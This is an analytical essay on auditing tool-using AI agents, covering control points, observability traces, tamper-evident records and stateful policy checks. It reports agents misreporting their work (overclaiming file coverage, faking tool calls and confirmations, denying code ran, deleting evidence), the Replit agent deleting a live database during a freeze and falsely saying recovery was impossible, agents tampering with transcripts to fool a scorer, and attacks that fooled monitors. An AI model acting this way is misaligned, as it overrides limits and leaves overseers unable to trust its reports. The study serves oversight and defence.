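*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) checks existing logs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads, against rules requiring approval before various kinds of risky action. None of the 6,899 runs recorded an approval. The monitor treated each missing approval as a violation, so in effect it flagged every risky action. It caught 70.1% of the successful attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. In the banking tasks, where moving money is the job, it flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

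An approval field would not have helped in this case, because the user in AgentDojo sends a single message at the start and has no later chance to approve anything. In 52.5% of 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a benchmark built around longer conversations with customers, the same researchers found explicit permission before the agent changed anything. A company therefore needs an approval step as well as a field to record it. Both benchmarks are research tools, so these figures don't show how many companies have the same gap. Kekatos and colleagues propose a minimum of twelve fields for each event, including the time, the recipient, an approval identifier, the source of the data, and the state before and after. A program can record most of these with little overhead when it makes the call.

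Even when a record includes the field, its contents may be false. In one of their banking tests, the monitor trusted payees who had appeared earlier in the run as known account holders. Planting one line formatted like a directory entry reversed the monitor's verdict on 94% of the payments it had flagged. The attack stopped working entirely when the monitor accepted only names returned by a lookup the agent had actually made, with no loss of detection. The two versions gave identical results on unattacked logs, so a company that tested only those would have had no reason to prefer the safer one.

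### Proving that every email complied

Companies often want to make claims about all their agents' actions, such as "a person approves every external email". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) extends the framework of *Auditable Agents*, which Zhao co-wrote, to such claims. Before anyone reads a record, the company has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

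Zhao and colleagues give the example of an invented firm that makes this claim about its emails with attachments in March 2026. The firm's policy requires an approval that names the recipient and the exact attachment. The agent, the server that issues approvals, and the mail gateway all keep relevant records. For one email, the agent's chat window logged that a user clicked to confirm, but the approval server's complete log has no matching approval. That email violated the policy, which is enough to contradict the claim about the whole month. For another email, the approval server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. Zhao and colleagues call this email undecidable because the surviving record contains no approval, but one may well have existed.

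Supporting the claim that every email complied is much harder than refuting it. If the agent sent one unapproved email in March and left it out of its log, the log would be the same as if that email had never been sent. No sound method that relies on the log alone can therefore conclude that every email complied. Signatures and hash chains don't change this, since the missing email never had an entry to protect. The company needs a record from somebody else that would have captured the email.

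A defender of the by-product view can reply that a control point is this second record-keeper, because it sits outside the agent's reach. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for that reply in *Hearsay*. In all sixteen agent frameworks they examined, the harness was the only writer of the record. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, refused some of the model's replies and saved neither the reply nor the refusal, the same gap as with the blocked email. The researchers also made another harness falsify its own record in 28 runs, and its hash chain verified every time.

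When they kept a separate log outside the harness, automatically comparing it with the harness's record exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Asking three language models to read the records worked less well. Two of them accused clean records rarely or moderately often but noticed only 49% of the alterations, while the third noticed 85% but also accused 42% of the clean records. The outside log had to cover the programs that ran as well as the messages to and from the model, because the harness could otherwise have sent the model the same false information it wrote in the record.

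Zhao and colleagues require more for independence than keeping the record out of the agent's reach. They treat the agent and the team that runs it as one party, so if that team also manages the control point and can edit its log, the record is still the company's own account of its conduct.

### What the control point misses

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that many failures start inside the harness, between one tool call and the next. The harness summarises long histories to save space, stores notes for later sessions and restores earlier states after an error. If a summary drops the employee's instruction to leave out account numbers, the agent may put them in the email, and the tool call will look normal. Shah and Kathrotia ran 240 multi-step tests and injected a fault into half of them. The faults included dropped instructions, approvals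 the agent used twice, and sub-agents that exceeded their permissions. A log of tool calls alone exposed 16.7% of the faults. A log that also recorded what passed between the agent's context, memory, tools and sub-agents exposed 98.3%, and neither log produced any false alarms.

They built the system themselves and chose faults that occur at the points it records, so the gap is weak evidence of how often a log of tool calls would fail in practice. It does show that such a log can accurately record every outside action and still not explain why the agent took it. Recording the extra events adds little delay, with a median below 0.1 milliseconds for checks that don't need a language model. A company could therefore extend its control point to cover these events, but they have no outside effect, and premise 1 doesn't require the company to check such events.

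Delegation is hard to trace even when the control point sees the resulting action. Nian and colleagues find that enforcement directly supports four of their five conditions but only partly supports responsibility attribution, because the control point usually sees which component made the call but not the full chain of delegation behind it. Aegis, the control point described earlier, records only the immediate caller and the session. To preserve the chain, Shah and Kathrotia would record the task, the source of its inputs, the permissions passed down and the result returned at each handover. A program could then check that no handover had expanded the permissions. Tracing the chain is harder when the agents come from different suppliers whose software records events in different formats. When several agents influence one another, their contributions may form a network rather than a single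 chain.

A complete chain would show which component introduced the private details, but not whether the employee, the agent's owner or the software supplier should answer for them. Shah and Kathrotia therefore keep technical attribution separate from legal and organisational responsibility.

A record of fields is not enough to check the most important rule in the email case, "Do not disclose anything that could identify the customer." This rule is semantic, so whether a message complies depends on what the text means. A message with no name in it may still identify someone by mentioning a rare illness and a small town. Kekatos and colleagues tried their structural rules on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe, and flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe cases involved content, such as leaked private information or bad advice,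 that did not affect the structure of the calls.

This limits automatic checking more than it limits auditing. If the record keeps the full text, a compliance officer can read the email and judge whether it identified the customer. A language model could do the same at greater scale, and the company could store the model's instructions and answer for a person to review later. Either method requires the company to keep the text, including the private details that caused the complaint. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the principle of holding as little personal data as possible, but they do not resolve the conflict.

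Some of the evidence may also belong to someone else. The outside service in the email case has its own log of what it received and how it used it, and the company may have no right to see that log. Staff may copy an agent's output into a report or a ticketing system, which removes the details of who produced it. Each organisation might hold a well-protected record of its own part, but Nian and colleagues list it as an open problem to combine such records into one verdict without giving any party the full record. A control point cannot solve this, because it records only what crosses its own boundary.

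### Security flaws in public projects

Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source agent projects to show that the gap is real: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The scan produced 617 security findings and classed 269 (44%) as critical. Tool functions that accepted unchecked input from the model accounted for 64% of all findings.

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes the scanner, which reads an agent's code and configuration without running the agent. It looks for problems such as exposed passwords, excessive permissions and model output that can reach a dangerous command. It found 40 of the 42 known vulnerabilities in a test set that its developers assembled, and raised 6 false alarms. But when Nian and colleagues used a later version to scan OpenClaw, a large open-source assistant, automated triage dismissed 615 of 680 findings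 as likely false positives, mostly because the scanner had flagged privileges that OpenClaw grants on purpose.

None of the 617 findings measures auditability directly, and a project could keep an excellent log or none whatever its scan result. Nian and colleagues describe the findings as proxies and argue that a system with basic security flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. That argument is reasonable when the agent's own software writes the log, because an attacker who takes over the agent can then corrupt it. It is much weaker when a control point outside the agent's reach writes the log. The findings are therefore a better argument for having a control point than for doubting its record. The survey by Dai and colleagues is more direct evidence of a gap, because they searched the source code of sixteen frameworks for a record that an outsider could verify and found none.

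### Recovering evidence from the text alone

If the logs are gone, the agent's output may be all that is left. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, describe a way to work out which of several agents wrote each part of a text. Each agent has a secret key. As it writes, the key slightly shifts the probabilities of different words, too little for a reader to notice but enough to leave a statistical pattern. An auditor who holds the keys slides a window along the finished text and computes a score for each agent a at each position t:

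f(t, a) = (1/w) × the sum of x_j(a) over the w words or word fragments in the window

where x_j(a) measures how well the j-th fragment fits agent a's pattern. The agent with the highest score probably wrote that stretch, and a change in the leading agent suggests a boundary.

Nian and colleagues report in *Auditable Agents* that, with four to six agents, the method attributed between 81.8% and 86.7% of the text to the right agent. The overlap between recovered and true segments was between 0.814 and 0.843 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the similarity between the recovered and true order of speakers was between 0.912 and 0.949. In a harder test based on transcripts of failed tasks, with all agent names removed, agent-level accuracy was only 21.51% to 24.45%, compared with 0% to 4.17% for the alternatives. That is too low to justify assigning blame.

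The method recovers the order in which agents' text appears in the final output, which may differ from the order in which they communicated. It works only if every agent cooperated in advance, so a company cannot apply it to an email that an ordinary agent has already sent. In the email case, it could help establish whether the planning agent or the email agent wrote the offending sentence, but not whether a manager approved the message or a policy check blocked an earlier one. It also cannot repair a record that someone has altered.

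Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they helped develop the scanner, the control point and the recovery method, and that all the systems they studied were open source. They also acknowledge that they tested each part separately and have not fully audited any deployed system. They therefore make a stronger case that control points can produce useful evidence than that this evidence would be enough for an audit.

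### By-product or design goal

Nian and colleagues give arguments for both sides of the dispute about premise 3. They say that enforcement "generates structured evidence as a byproduct", which is almost exactly what the by-product view requires. But they mainly argue that auditability should be a design goal in its own right.

These positions are compatible because a control point produces good evidence about some questions and not others. To enforce a structural rule, it must have every field the rule needs. If it stores those fields, an auditor can later determine whether each rule it enforced was followed, so the undecidability result does not affect rules that were in force at the time. But a control point can block a bad email without storing the fields it used, so somebody has to choose to store them.

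Questions that no rule covered are harder to answer. After the complaint, the company might want to know whether the agent sent the outside service details about customers who had refused to have their data shared. If no rule used those refusals, the control point wouldn't have looked them up, and the record won't contain them. The company may be able to reconstruct the answer from its customer database, but only if the database keeps old values.

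Nian and colleagues suggest that developers publish an Auditability Card, a short form with one question for each condition and a sixth about missing logs. They fill one in for Aegis as an illustration:

| Question | Partial answer for Aegis |
|---|---|
| Which relevant actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with name, full arguments, output, time and decision |
| Which phases does the record cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not delegation |
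| Which policies can a machine check? | Configurable structural rules, with the decision stored beside each call |
| What chain of responsibility is available? | The immediate caller and session, with only part of the chain above them |
| What protects the record from changes? | Signed and hash-chained entries |
| What happens when logs are missing? | No built-in recovery; depends on outside evidence |

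Aegis does well at recording the actions it checks and protecting those entries, the parts of auditing closest to its purpose as a security tool. A company that bought it for security would get most of an audit record without further work. The company would have to decide what else to record before anything went wrong if it wanted to trace an email back through several agents or answer questions that Aegis's rules don't cover. Its security team could add the fields, but would need compliance officers and lawyers to say which questions they expect to face.

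## Observability and the difference between a log and an audit

A company with no control point may still have a lot of data about its agents, because its engineers collect logs, traces and measurements to keep them running. This practice is called observability, and it is mainly meant to help operators understand and repair a running system. If that data were enough for an audit, the company could label its existing logs as compliance records and account for its agents without checking any action beforehand. That would be much cheaper than the control point the by-product view requires.

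### What a trace contains

Observability tools record an agent's work as spans, which are timed entries for single operations, such as a call to the model or to a tool. Each span carries its own identifier, the identifier of the operation that started it, and one shared by everything in the same task. Software uses these identifiers to assemble the spans into a trace, a tree that shows which operation led to which. In the email case, a span for the whole task might last 14 seconds, with shorter spans beneath it for the model's responses and the three tool calls. If the query to the outside service took nine of those seconds, an engineer could quickly find the cause of the delay. The tools also average delay, errors and cost across many traces, and can estimate cost from the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model read and wrote.

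OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common names for this data. Without them, as the observability vendor OpenObserve points out, one engineer might label the model's name "model" and another "llm_model_name", and no dashboard could combine the two. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only the kind of operation and the model's provider every time an agent runs. Developers must also add the agent's name, the model and the conversation's identifier if they have them. Recording messages to and from the model is optional, and OpenTelemetry warns that they are likely to contain personal information. A company could therefore follow the conventions exactly and have a trace of the email case without the email's text.

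A trace is easy to sell as an audit trail because it looks much like one, listing what an agent did in order and with times. *You Have to Be in the Execution Path*, an essay from The Unattested Agent, a newsletter that argues for control points, adds commercial reasons. Monitoring fits the tools companies already own and doesn't require changes to how agents are deployed. Vendors can tell customers they are already covered, and security chiefs can mark a requirement as met without installing anything new.

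### The same email, recorded twice

Suppose the agent asked to send the email, a manager approved it, and the mail server accepted it. An ordinary span and an action record of that event might look like this:

| | Trace span | Action record |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Ran the tool "send_email" | Send this exact text to this recipient |
| Time | Began 14:03:11, took 420 milliseconds | Requested 14:01:50, approved 14:03:10, sent 14:03:11 |
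| Actor | Agent "customer-mail", conversation 8841 | Employee 2207, through "customer-mail", with permission to write to approved contacts |
| Rule | – | External email rule, version 12 |
| Decision | – | Escalated, then approved by manager 318 |
| Result | No error | Accepted by the mail server, with its confirmation number |
| Protection | – | Signed and chained to the previous entry |

An auditor could use them to answer different questions:

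| Audit question | Trace span | Action record |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent call the email tool, and when? | Yes | Yes |
| What did the model read just before the call? | Yes, if the company records messages | No |
| What did the email say? | Only if the company records content | Yes |
| On whose authority did the agent act? | No | Yes |
| Which version of which rule applied? | No | Yes |
| Did a person approve this text beforehand? | No | Yes |
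| Has anyone altered the entry since? | No | Yes |
| Should the agent write to customers at all? | No | No |

The Unattested Agent's *A Decision Trace Is Not a Log* makes a similar comparison, using the example of an agent that opens a payroll file. The log shows the file's name, the time and a success code. The fuller record shows that the agent's role did not cover sensitive files, that a person approved the request 47 seconds later, and that the control point removed salaries and social security numbers before the agent saw the contents. An investigator who had only the log might conclude that the agent had read everyone's salary.

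### What makes a record evidence

Krti Tallam draws the distinction most carefully, in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. Developers write logs for other developers to read when something breaks, and each log contains whatever the author of that piece of code chose to include. An audit record has to serve an auditor, a regulator or an incident responder who may arrive years later with access to only part of the system. Tallam therefore requires audit records to be structured by contract, complete by construction, tamper-evident and reconstructible from partial information. A company that "emits logs and tags them for compliance" does not meet this standard. The record for an action a is

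e(a) = ⟨Π, D(a), C, R, χ, μ⟩

where Π is the delegation chain with the permissions held at each step, D(a) is the decision, and C is the set of policy clauses behind it. R contains each enforcing system's report of whether it carried out its part of the decision, χ links the record to related ones, and μ is the cryptographic protection.

Tallam says an auditor can re-run a decision from the recorded chain, action and clauses and get the same answer. But the decision algorithm also reads the session state, such as whether the agent has already opened customer records, and the formula doesn't include that state. The approval rule in the email case depends on this fact. An auditor would have to work it out from earlier records, using the links in χ, so re-running the decision would fail if those records were missing.

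A record is structured by contract if every entry must have the same fields. OpenTelemetry's conventions are a step towards this, but most of their fields are conditional or optional, and the names still change. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, reported in May that the conventions for generative AI were still in "Development" status. One release had renamed the field for the model's provider. OpenTelemetry tells developers of existing tools to keep producing the old version by default, so two agents in one company may use different names for the same fact. Engineers can tolerate this because they mostly study recent data, but an auditor who compares this year's emails with those from three years ago may have to translate between versions.

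"Complete by construction" means that the system can't make a decision without recording it. Observability tools often keep only a sample of traces to save money. If a company keeps one trace in ten at random, there is a 90% chance that it has discarded the trace of any particular email. Engineers accept this loss because the remaining traces are enough to estimate average delay. Tallam's design produces one record for every decision, and each system that enforces the decision adds a signed report of what it did.

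Logs often don't record who had authority for an action. The attributes that OpenTelemetry lists for creating and running agents don't include who authorised an action, whether anyone approved it or which version of a policy applied. Developers can add their own fields, and a control point could record its decision in an ordinary span. But if no component evaluated a policy before the agent acted, there is no decision to record, as with the missing approvals in AgentDojo.

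Most ordinary logs also lack protection against editing, and agents may interfere with them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites an investigation by the AI evaluation group METR into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face's infrastructure. The agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Signing such a transcript would only preserve the faked calls. Tallam also notes that deleting old records, as many companies' retention rules require, can break the chain. The company must then keep cryptographic proofs of the deleted entries or accept that nobody can check the chain before a certain date.

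Reconstructibility, the least familiar of Tallam's requirements, means that an auditor with only some of the records can still set an outer limit on what the agent did, and that each further record narrows that limit or leaves it unchanged. Suppose the record of the email is lost but the record of the delegation survives, and it shows that the agent was only allowed to read customer files and write to approved contacts. The auditor can't tell whether the agent sent an email, but can rule out that it moved money. The auditor also needs to know that a record is missing, or they could mistake the gap for inactivity. Tallam tested this on a thousand synthetic workflows and the limit was never too narrow, but those workflows took place entirely inside the system. An agent that still had a password to the payment service that everyone had forgotten about could have moved money whatever its delegation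 record showed.

### Being in the execution path

The Unattested Agent objects to observability mainly because an alert may arrive after the agent has finished acting. An agent can make ten tool calls in two seconds, enough to read a database, extract personal details and post them to an outside service. Faster detection doesn't solve this, because a tool that evaluates an action after it has run can't stop it. The essay compares this with network security, where companies first used intrusion detection systems that watched traffic and raised alarms, and later added intrusion prevention systems that sat in the path of the traffic and blocked it. Web application firewalls and API gateways followed the same pattern.

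This is a good argument for control points wherever an effect is hard to reverse, as with an email to an outsider. It is weaker when a company can easily undo the damage. If an agent mislabels a support ticket, correcting the mistake an hour later may take less work than checking every label beforehand. A log that comes too late to prevent harm can also still be good evidence, just as courts accept security camera footage even though the camera can't stop a burglary.

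The newsletter also claims that only a component in the execution path can produce a proper record of a decision. This is right about the policy verdict, which doesn't exist until something evaluates the request. But the newsletter overstates its case when it says that an observer in that position "sees everything". A proxy between an agent and its tools can observe the calls that pass through it, but not the faults inside the harness that Shah and Kathrotia tested for.

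### An agent's account of its own work

The weakest kind of log is the agent's own description of what it did. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on changes. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had run unauthorised commands and panicked. It also told him that he could not get the data back. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the agent said it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback function worked when Lemkin tried it.

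The agent's account mixed truth and falsehood. It correctly reported the deletion, which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged. Its claim that recovery was impossible was false, and The Stack quotes Masad confirming that Replit had backups and a one-click restore. Its explanation that it had panicked had no independent support, because the agent gave it only in answer to a question. A language model can produce a false confession as easily as a false denial, so the usual reason for believing a confession, the expectation that people won't incriminate themselves falsely, doesn't apply. Shortly before the deletion, Lemkin had complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and false reports about its tests. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged its account.

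Replit's remedy was to limit the agent's access, which did not require better logs. According to SaaStr, applications on the platform had previously used one database for both testing and live customers. Replit's documentation now says that the agent's sessions connect to a development database separate from the live one. An independent database log would have shown Lemkin which commands had run, but only a limit on the agent's access could have saved the data.

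Smyth and colleagues measured how common false reports are, which one incident can't show. They tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, by asking agents to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and report how much they had covered. Each set was small enough for every model to read at once, and nobody had broken the tools or told the agents to cheat. They then compared each report with the transcript of the agent's tool calls. They were lenient, counting a file as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it.

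Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading, either because it claimed a complete review (52.8%) or because it didn't mention the gap (27.5%). About 55% of all runs therefore produced a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. When the researchers required agents to delegate work to sub-agents, more reviews were complete, but the agents reported the incomplete ones no more honestly.

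Smyth and colleagues chose large, tedious tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to agents in general. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which they also cite, looked at 20,574 real coding sessions and found that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment, not of all sessions.

Agents also give false reports about actions with outside effects. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that claimed to have sent a message or redacted a file without making the necessary tool call. In one test, an agent clicked a button to pay for a trip and reported a confirmation that had never appeared. It then created real calendar entries from booking details it had never seen. Someone who later found those entries might take them as evidence that the booking existed.

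Independent checks seem to make false claims of success much less common. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, of which 1,730 ended in failure. Agents had falsely claimed success in 45% of the failed airline conversations and 47% of the failed retail ones, but only 3% of the failed telecom ones. Advani suggests that this may be because the simulated telecom customer could also check the state of the system. However, telecom was the only one of the three settings where the customer could do this, and it may have differed in other ways.

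Advani also tested whether a second language model could catch false claims by reading the full conversation, which is a common way to monitor agents. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65, even with a full description of what the agent should have done. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as proof that the work was complete. A simple classifier trained on similar conversations scored 0.83 by counting words and pairs of words. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. But a company can often avoid the problem by checking the database for the refund.

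### What observability adds

Smyth and colleagues used transcripts of the agents' tool calls, which are observability data, to catch them. "Self-reporting" can therefore refer to evidence of very different quality. The model writes the final message and can put anything in it. The harness logs the tool calls as it runs them, so the model's claims don't directly affect the log. The log is therefore much better evidence than the message, although Dai and colleagues showed that a compromised harness can falsify it.

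Data from outside the harness is better still. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in workspaces where a planted file had the same name as a software library, so programs loaded the planted code by mistake. The code ran in 62 trials, but agents mentioned the security problem in only 13 of the final reports. In three of those 13, the agent denied that the code had run, although independent logs had recorded it running 2, 6 and 19 times. Some agents also deleted or overwrote the file showing that the code had run, so an inspector who looked only at the finished workspace would have found nothing, but the file system's log preserved the evidence.

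A control point that approved the agents' commands could easily have missed this code, because it ran as a side effect. Observability can cover code that runs this way, as well as programs that staff installed without telling anyone and connections that nobody knew were open. But it can also miss activity. The study of 20,574 sessions lists this as a source of error, because tool calls and file edits may happen outside the chat logs and a reader may then conclude that an agent did nothing when it had done the work.

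Observability is also the better source on why an agent acted. If the outside service's reply contained a hidden instruction to include the customer's account number, the control point's entry for the email would show the number but not why the agent included it. A trace with recorded messages would show the reply immediately before the draft. This could also help a reviewer before the email is sent. *Why human approval is not enough* (Sandle, 2026) argues that a company should ask whether a reviewer can understand why an agent reached its conclusion. A manager who sees only a plausible email may approve it, but seeing the strange reply as well would give them a reason to refuse. The reply is evidence of what the model received, whereas the model's written reasoning is another self-report, which Anthropic's investigators had already come to regret relying on.

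Traces can also reveal gradual change. Suppose that after a model update, the agent starts querying the outside service four times per email instead of once. The control point permits every query, so no single entry looks wrong. A chart of queries per email would show the change within a day, and the company could then ask whether four times as much customer data is going to the service.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for security chiefs, combines three sources of this kind. Data from the gateway, a control point, shows which action the agent attempted and with what authority. Data from the endpoint, the computer where the agent runs, shows the machine's state at the time. Data from the harness helps explain the agent's purpose and which credentials it used. In the email case, the gateway would have the approved message, the endpoint might show a second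 program contacting the mail server, and the harness would have the outside service's reply. OpenAI also separates enforced controls from advisory checks, such as a model that reviews actions and recommends escalation. It warns companies never to rely on advisory checks alone to stop an effect that must not happen automatically.

The minimum data that OpenAI lists under observability includes the person who started the task, the relevant policy, any approvals, the decision and the resulting effect, which together make up nearly the whole action record. The critics would keep observability too. The Unattested Agent says nobody should switch off their monitoring tools, and objects only to treating them as the foundation. Tallam wants companies to send audit records to their existing storage and monitoring systems, with identifiers that match those in their traces. The disagreement is therefore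 about relying on observability alone. An auditor cares much more about which component wrote a field, and whether the agent could have influenced it, than about which product stores it.

This supports the by-product view on software, since a company can keep its evidence in its existing tools. It also weakens premise 3, because the control point's record often needs other sources to explain an action or expose one that bypassed the check. Security teams have long collected logs from endpoints and networks, so gathering these other records doesn't by itself require a new discipline. Deciding how much to collect is harder. OpenAI advises companies to keep references and details of decisions but to minimise the content of prompts and messages, because storing it can create privacy obligations. In the email case, that could mean deleting the reply that explains the leak. A security team can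 carry out a policy of keeping this content or minimising it, but the employees and customers whose words are recorded also have an interest in which one the company chooses.

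## Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden result

A control point can judge every single action correctly and still let a company's policy fail, because some policies are about what several actions do together. This is a problem for premise 4, which holds that rules applied to one action at a time can express what the organisation cares about. In August 2026 the research firm Forrester published five tests that it expects most companies' controls to fail:

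- A company caps each transaction at $1,000. An agent that has to pay $5,000 makes five payments of $1,000, and each one passes.
- A support agent may look up individual customers. It opens 200 records one at a time and compiles them into a database that no single user is allowed to export.
- A company allows one marketing contact per customer per day. Five agents, each responsible for a different product line, contact the same customer on the same day.
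- An agent needs a procurement manager's approval for a supplier. It reports the low price, the fast delivery and the existing relationship, but leaves out a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit. The manager approves.
- A user asks for the cheapest compliant cloud host. During its research the agent starts to care more about how quickly the company could move, and it recommends a host that costs 40% more.

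These cases are the best technical evidence for the view that governing AI agents is a separate discipline, because the existing controls work as designed in each one. Forrester describes all five as unsolved, although its survey of products includes an answer to the split-payment case.

### Why the check needs a memory

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* treats the problem formally. An agent's path P is the sequence of steps it has taken so far, and a policy is a function

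π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity, s* is the action it proposes next, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the company's agents. The result is the probability that taking s* would break the policy. For most practical rules it is simply 0 or 1. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores P and Σ and considers only who is acting and what type of action it is.

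Suppose the company's real rule is that nobody may pay more than $1,000 on one invoice without a manager's approval. Compare a path P, in which the agent has paid nothing on the invoice, with a path P′, in which it has already paid $1,000. In both cases it now proposes the same action s*, a payment of $1,000. The rule requires

π(A, P, s*, Σ) = 0 and π(A, P′, s*, Σ) = 1

but a check without memory has only A and s* to go on. These are identical in the two cases, so it must give the same answer to both, and it will either block a permitted payment or allow a forbidden one. Lowering the cap doesn't help. With a cap of $100, the agent would simply need fifty payments instead of five.

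The control point can keep a short summary of the path instead of rereading all of it before every decision. The summary might include the total paid so far, the most sensitive data the agent has read, and whether a person has approved the task. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that a summary like this is enough for most rules companies want. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments, and its authors have ties to Kyvvu, which sells a policy engine of this kind.

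The paper also allows policies to return graded scores, which are harder to use. It combines them as

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

so if 20 policies each give an action a 5% chance of being a violation, the combined score is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A company could end up blocking an action that none of its policies would have blocked alone. Kyvvu's own scores are ratings of severity that nobody has yet calibrated against real violations, which is a good reason to prefer yes-or-no rules where they will do.

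### Five payments and a running total

For the split payment, the control point can keep a total T of the payments it has allowed on each invoice. When the agent asks to pay an amount a, the control point allows the payment if T + a is at most $1,000 and then adds a to T. Otherwise it sends the request to a manager and leaves T unchanged.

| Request | T before | T + a | Verdict under a cap on each payment | Verdict under a running total |
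|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $1,000 | Allow | Allow |
| 2 | $1,000 | $2,000 | Allow | Escalate |
| 3 to 5 | $1,000 | $2,000 | Allow | Escalate |

Under the cap, the supplier receives $5,000 without any manager hearing about it, while under the running total it receives $1,000 and a manager decides about the rest. The running total still allows a partial payment on a bill well over the limit. The control point can prevent this by looking up the invoice's full amount in the accounting system and escalating the first request.

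Forrester describes a similar solution from vendors of process software. They tie the payment process to the invoice's identifier and permit only one process per invoice, so the agent can't start a second one, however often it starts again. The software doesn't need to analyze the agent's plan to enforce this limit.

Both methods rely on the invoice number. If the agent can supply a new number with each payment, T starts from zero every time, so the number has to come from the accounting system. A supplier might also send five genuine invoices for $1,000 each. A total per supplier would catch this, but a year of ordinary small orders would also trigger escalation. Somebody with authority over spending has to decide what the cap is for, because that determines whether the five invoices evade it or are normal business.

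Running totals can also fail when several agents act at once. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give the example of a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily budget of 10. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit. If the control point checks both requests before either transfer goes through, it approves both, because 9 + 1 is within the budget each time, and the team spends 11. Peng and Wu ran 256 competing transfers against a budget with room for 50. Cedar, a policy engine from Amazon that received the current total with each request, let through 80.8 on average. Peng and Wu's own system, MasuGate, which protects the total from the check until the transfer is complete, let through exactly 50.

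Two existing governance tools had the same weakness in a simulated purchasing department. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed 71.6 purchases on average, of which 59.0 were valid. Omnigent completed 107.6, of which 66.2 were valid. All of MasuGate's 70.6 purchases were valid. Microsoft's built-in spending counter never failed. The toolkit's violations involved team budgets and stock levels, which were in a separate database that could change between the check and the purchase. Peng and Wu designed the simulation to produce many conflicts, so a typical company would probably see fewer. But any company whose agents share a budget could have this problem. Kyvvu's engine may also miss violations when many agents act at once.

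Waiting for a person makes the gap longer. If a manager takes an hour to approve a payment, other agents may spend the money during that hour. MasuGate can recheck the budget when the approval arrives, or it can reserve the money while the manager decides. In a test where other agents competed for the same budgets, MasuGate cancelled every pending approval when it rechecked the budget and none when it reserved the money. But all of these payments were entries in a single database. A bank's payment service can't take part in a database transaction, and Peng and Wu leave that case to future work.

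The five agents that contact one customer need the same mechanism, but they must share a counter keyed by customer and day. The control point has to reserve the day's contact before an agent sends its message, or all five could see a count of zero and send one. The company must also decide which messages count toward the limit. Otherwise a promotion sent in the morning could block a fraud warning in the afternoon.

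### What a monitor can enforce

Researchers established the limits of this kind of check long before companies used AI agents. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered any mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later, or what it would have done with different data. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some particular bad thing never happens. If an execution σ breaks a rule of this kind, it has already done so by some step i, and nothing that follows can repair it:

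σ breaks the rule ⇒ for some i, σ[..i]τ breaks the rule for every continuation τ

where σ[..i] means the first i steps of σ.

One of Schneider's examples within this limit is a rule that bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first, switches to the second when the program reads a file, and then blocks every message the program tries to send. The company in the email case could use a similar rule to stop an agent from writing to outsiders once it has opened customer records.

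A monitor can't enforce a guarantee that every customer who pays will receive the service. However long the customer has waited, the service might still arrive, so the rule is never definitely broken. The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else first, but it can't make the seller deliver. A company would have the same difficulty with a rule that its agent must eventually answer every complaint. Adding a deadline would let the monitor detect and report a late answer, but not prevent one, because it can't stop time from passing.

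Schneider's monitors can stop the split payment, the bulk export and the repeated contacts, because in each case a particular step makes the sequence forbidden. Basin et al. (2012) also count access control based on an agent's history among the rules these monitors can enforce. Schneider's theorem therefore does not support a separate discipline in these three cases, since a monitor that records earlier actions is enough.

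*More Enforceable Security Policies* describes monitors that can insert or suppress actions as well as stop the program, and shows that they can enforce a wider class of rules than Schneider's monitors can. For example, a control point that could acknowledge a complaint itself would not have to wait for the agent to do it.

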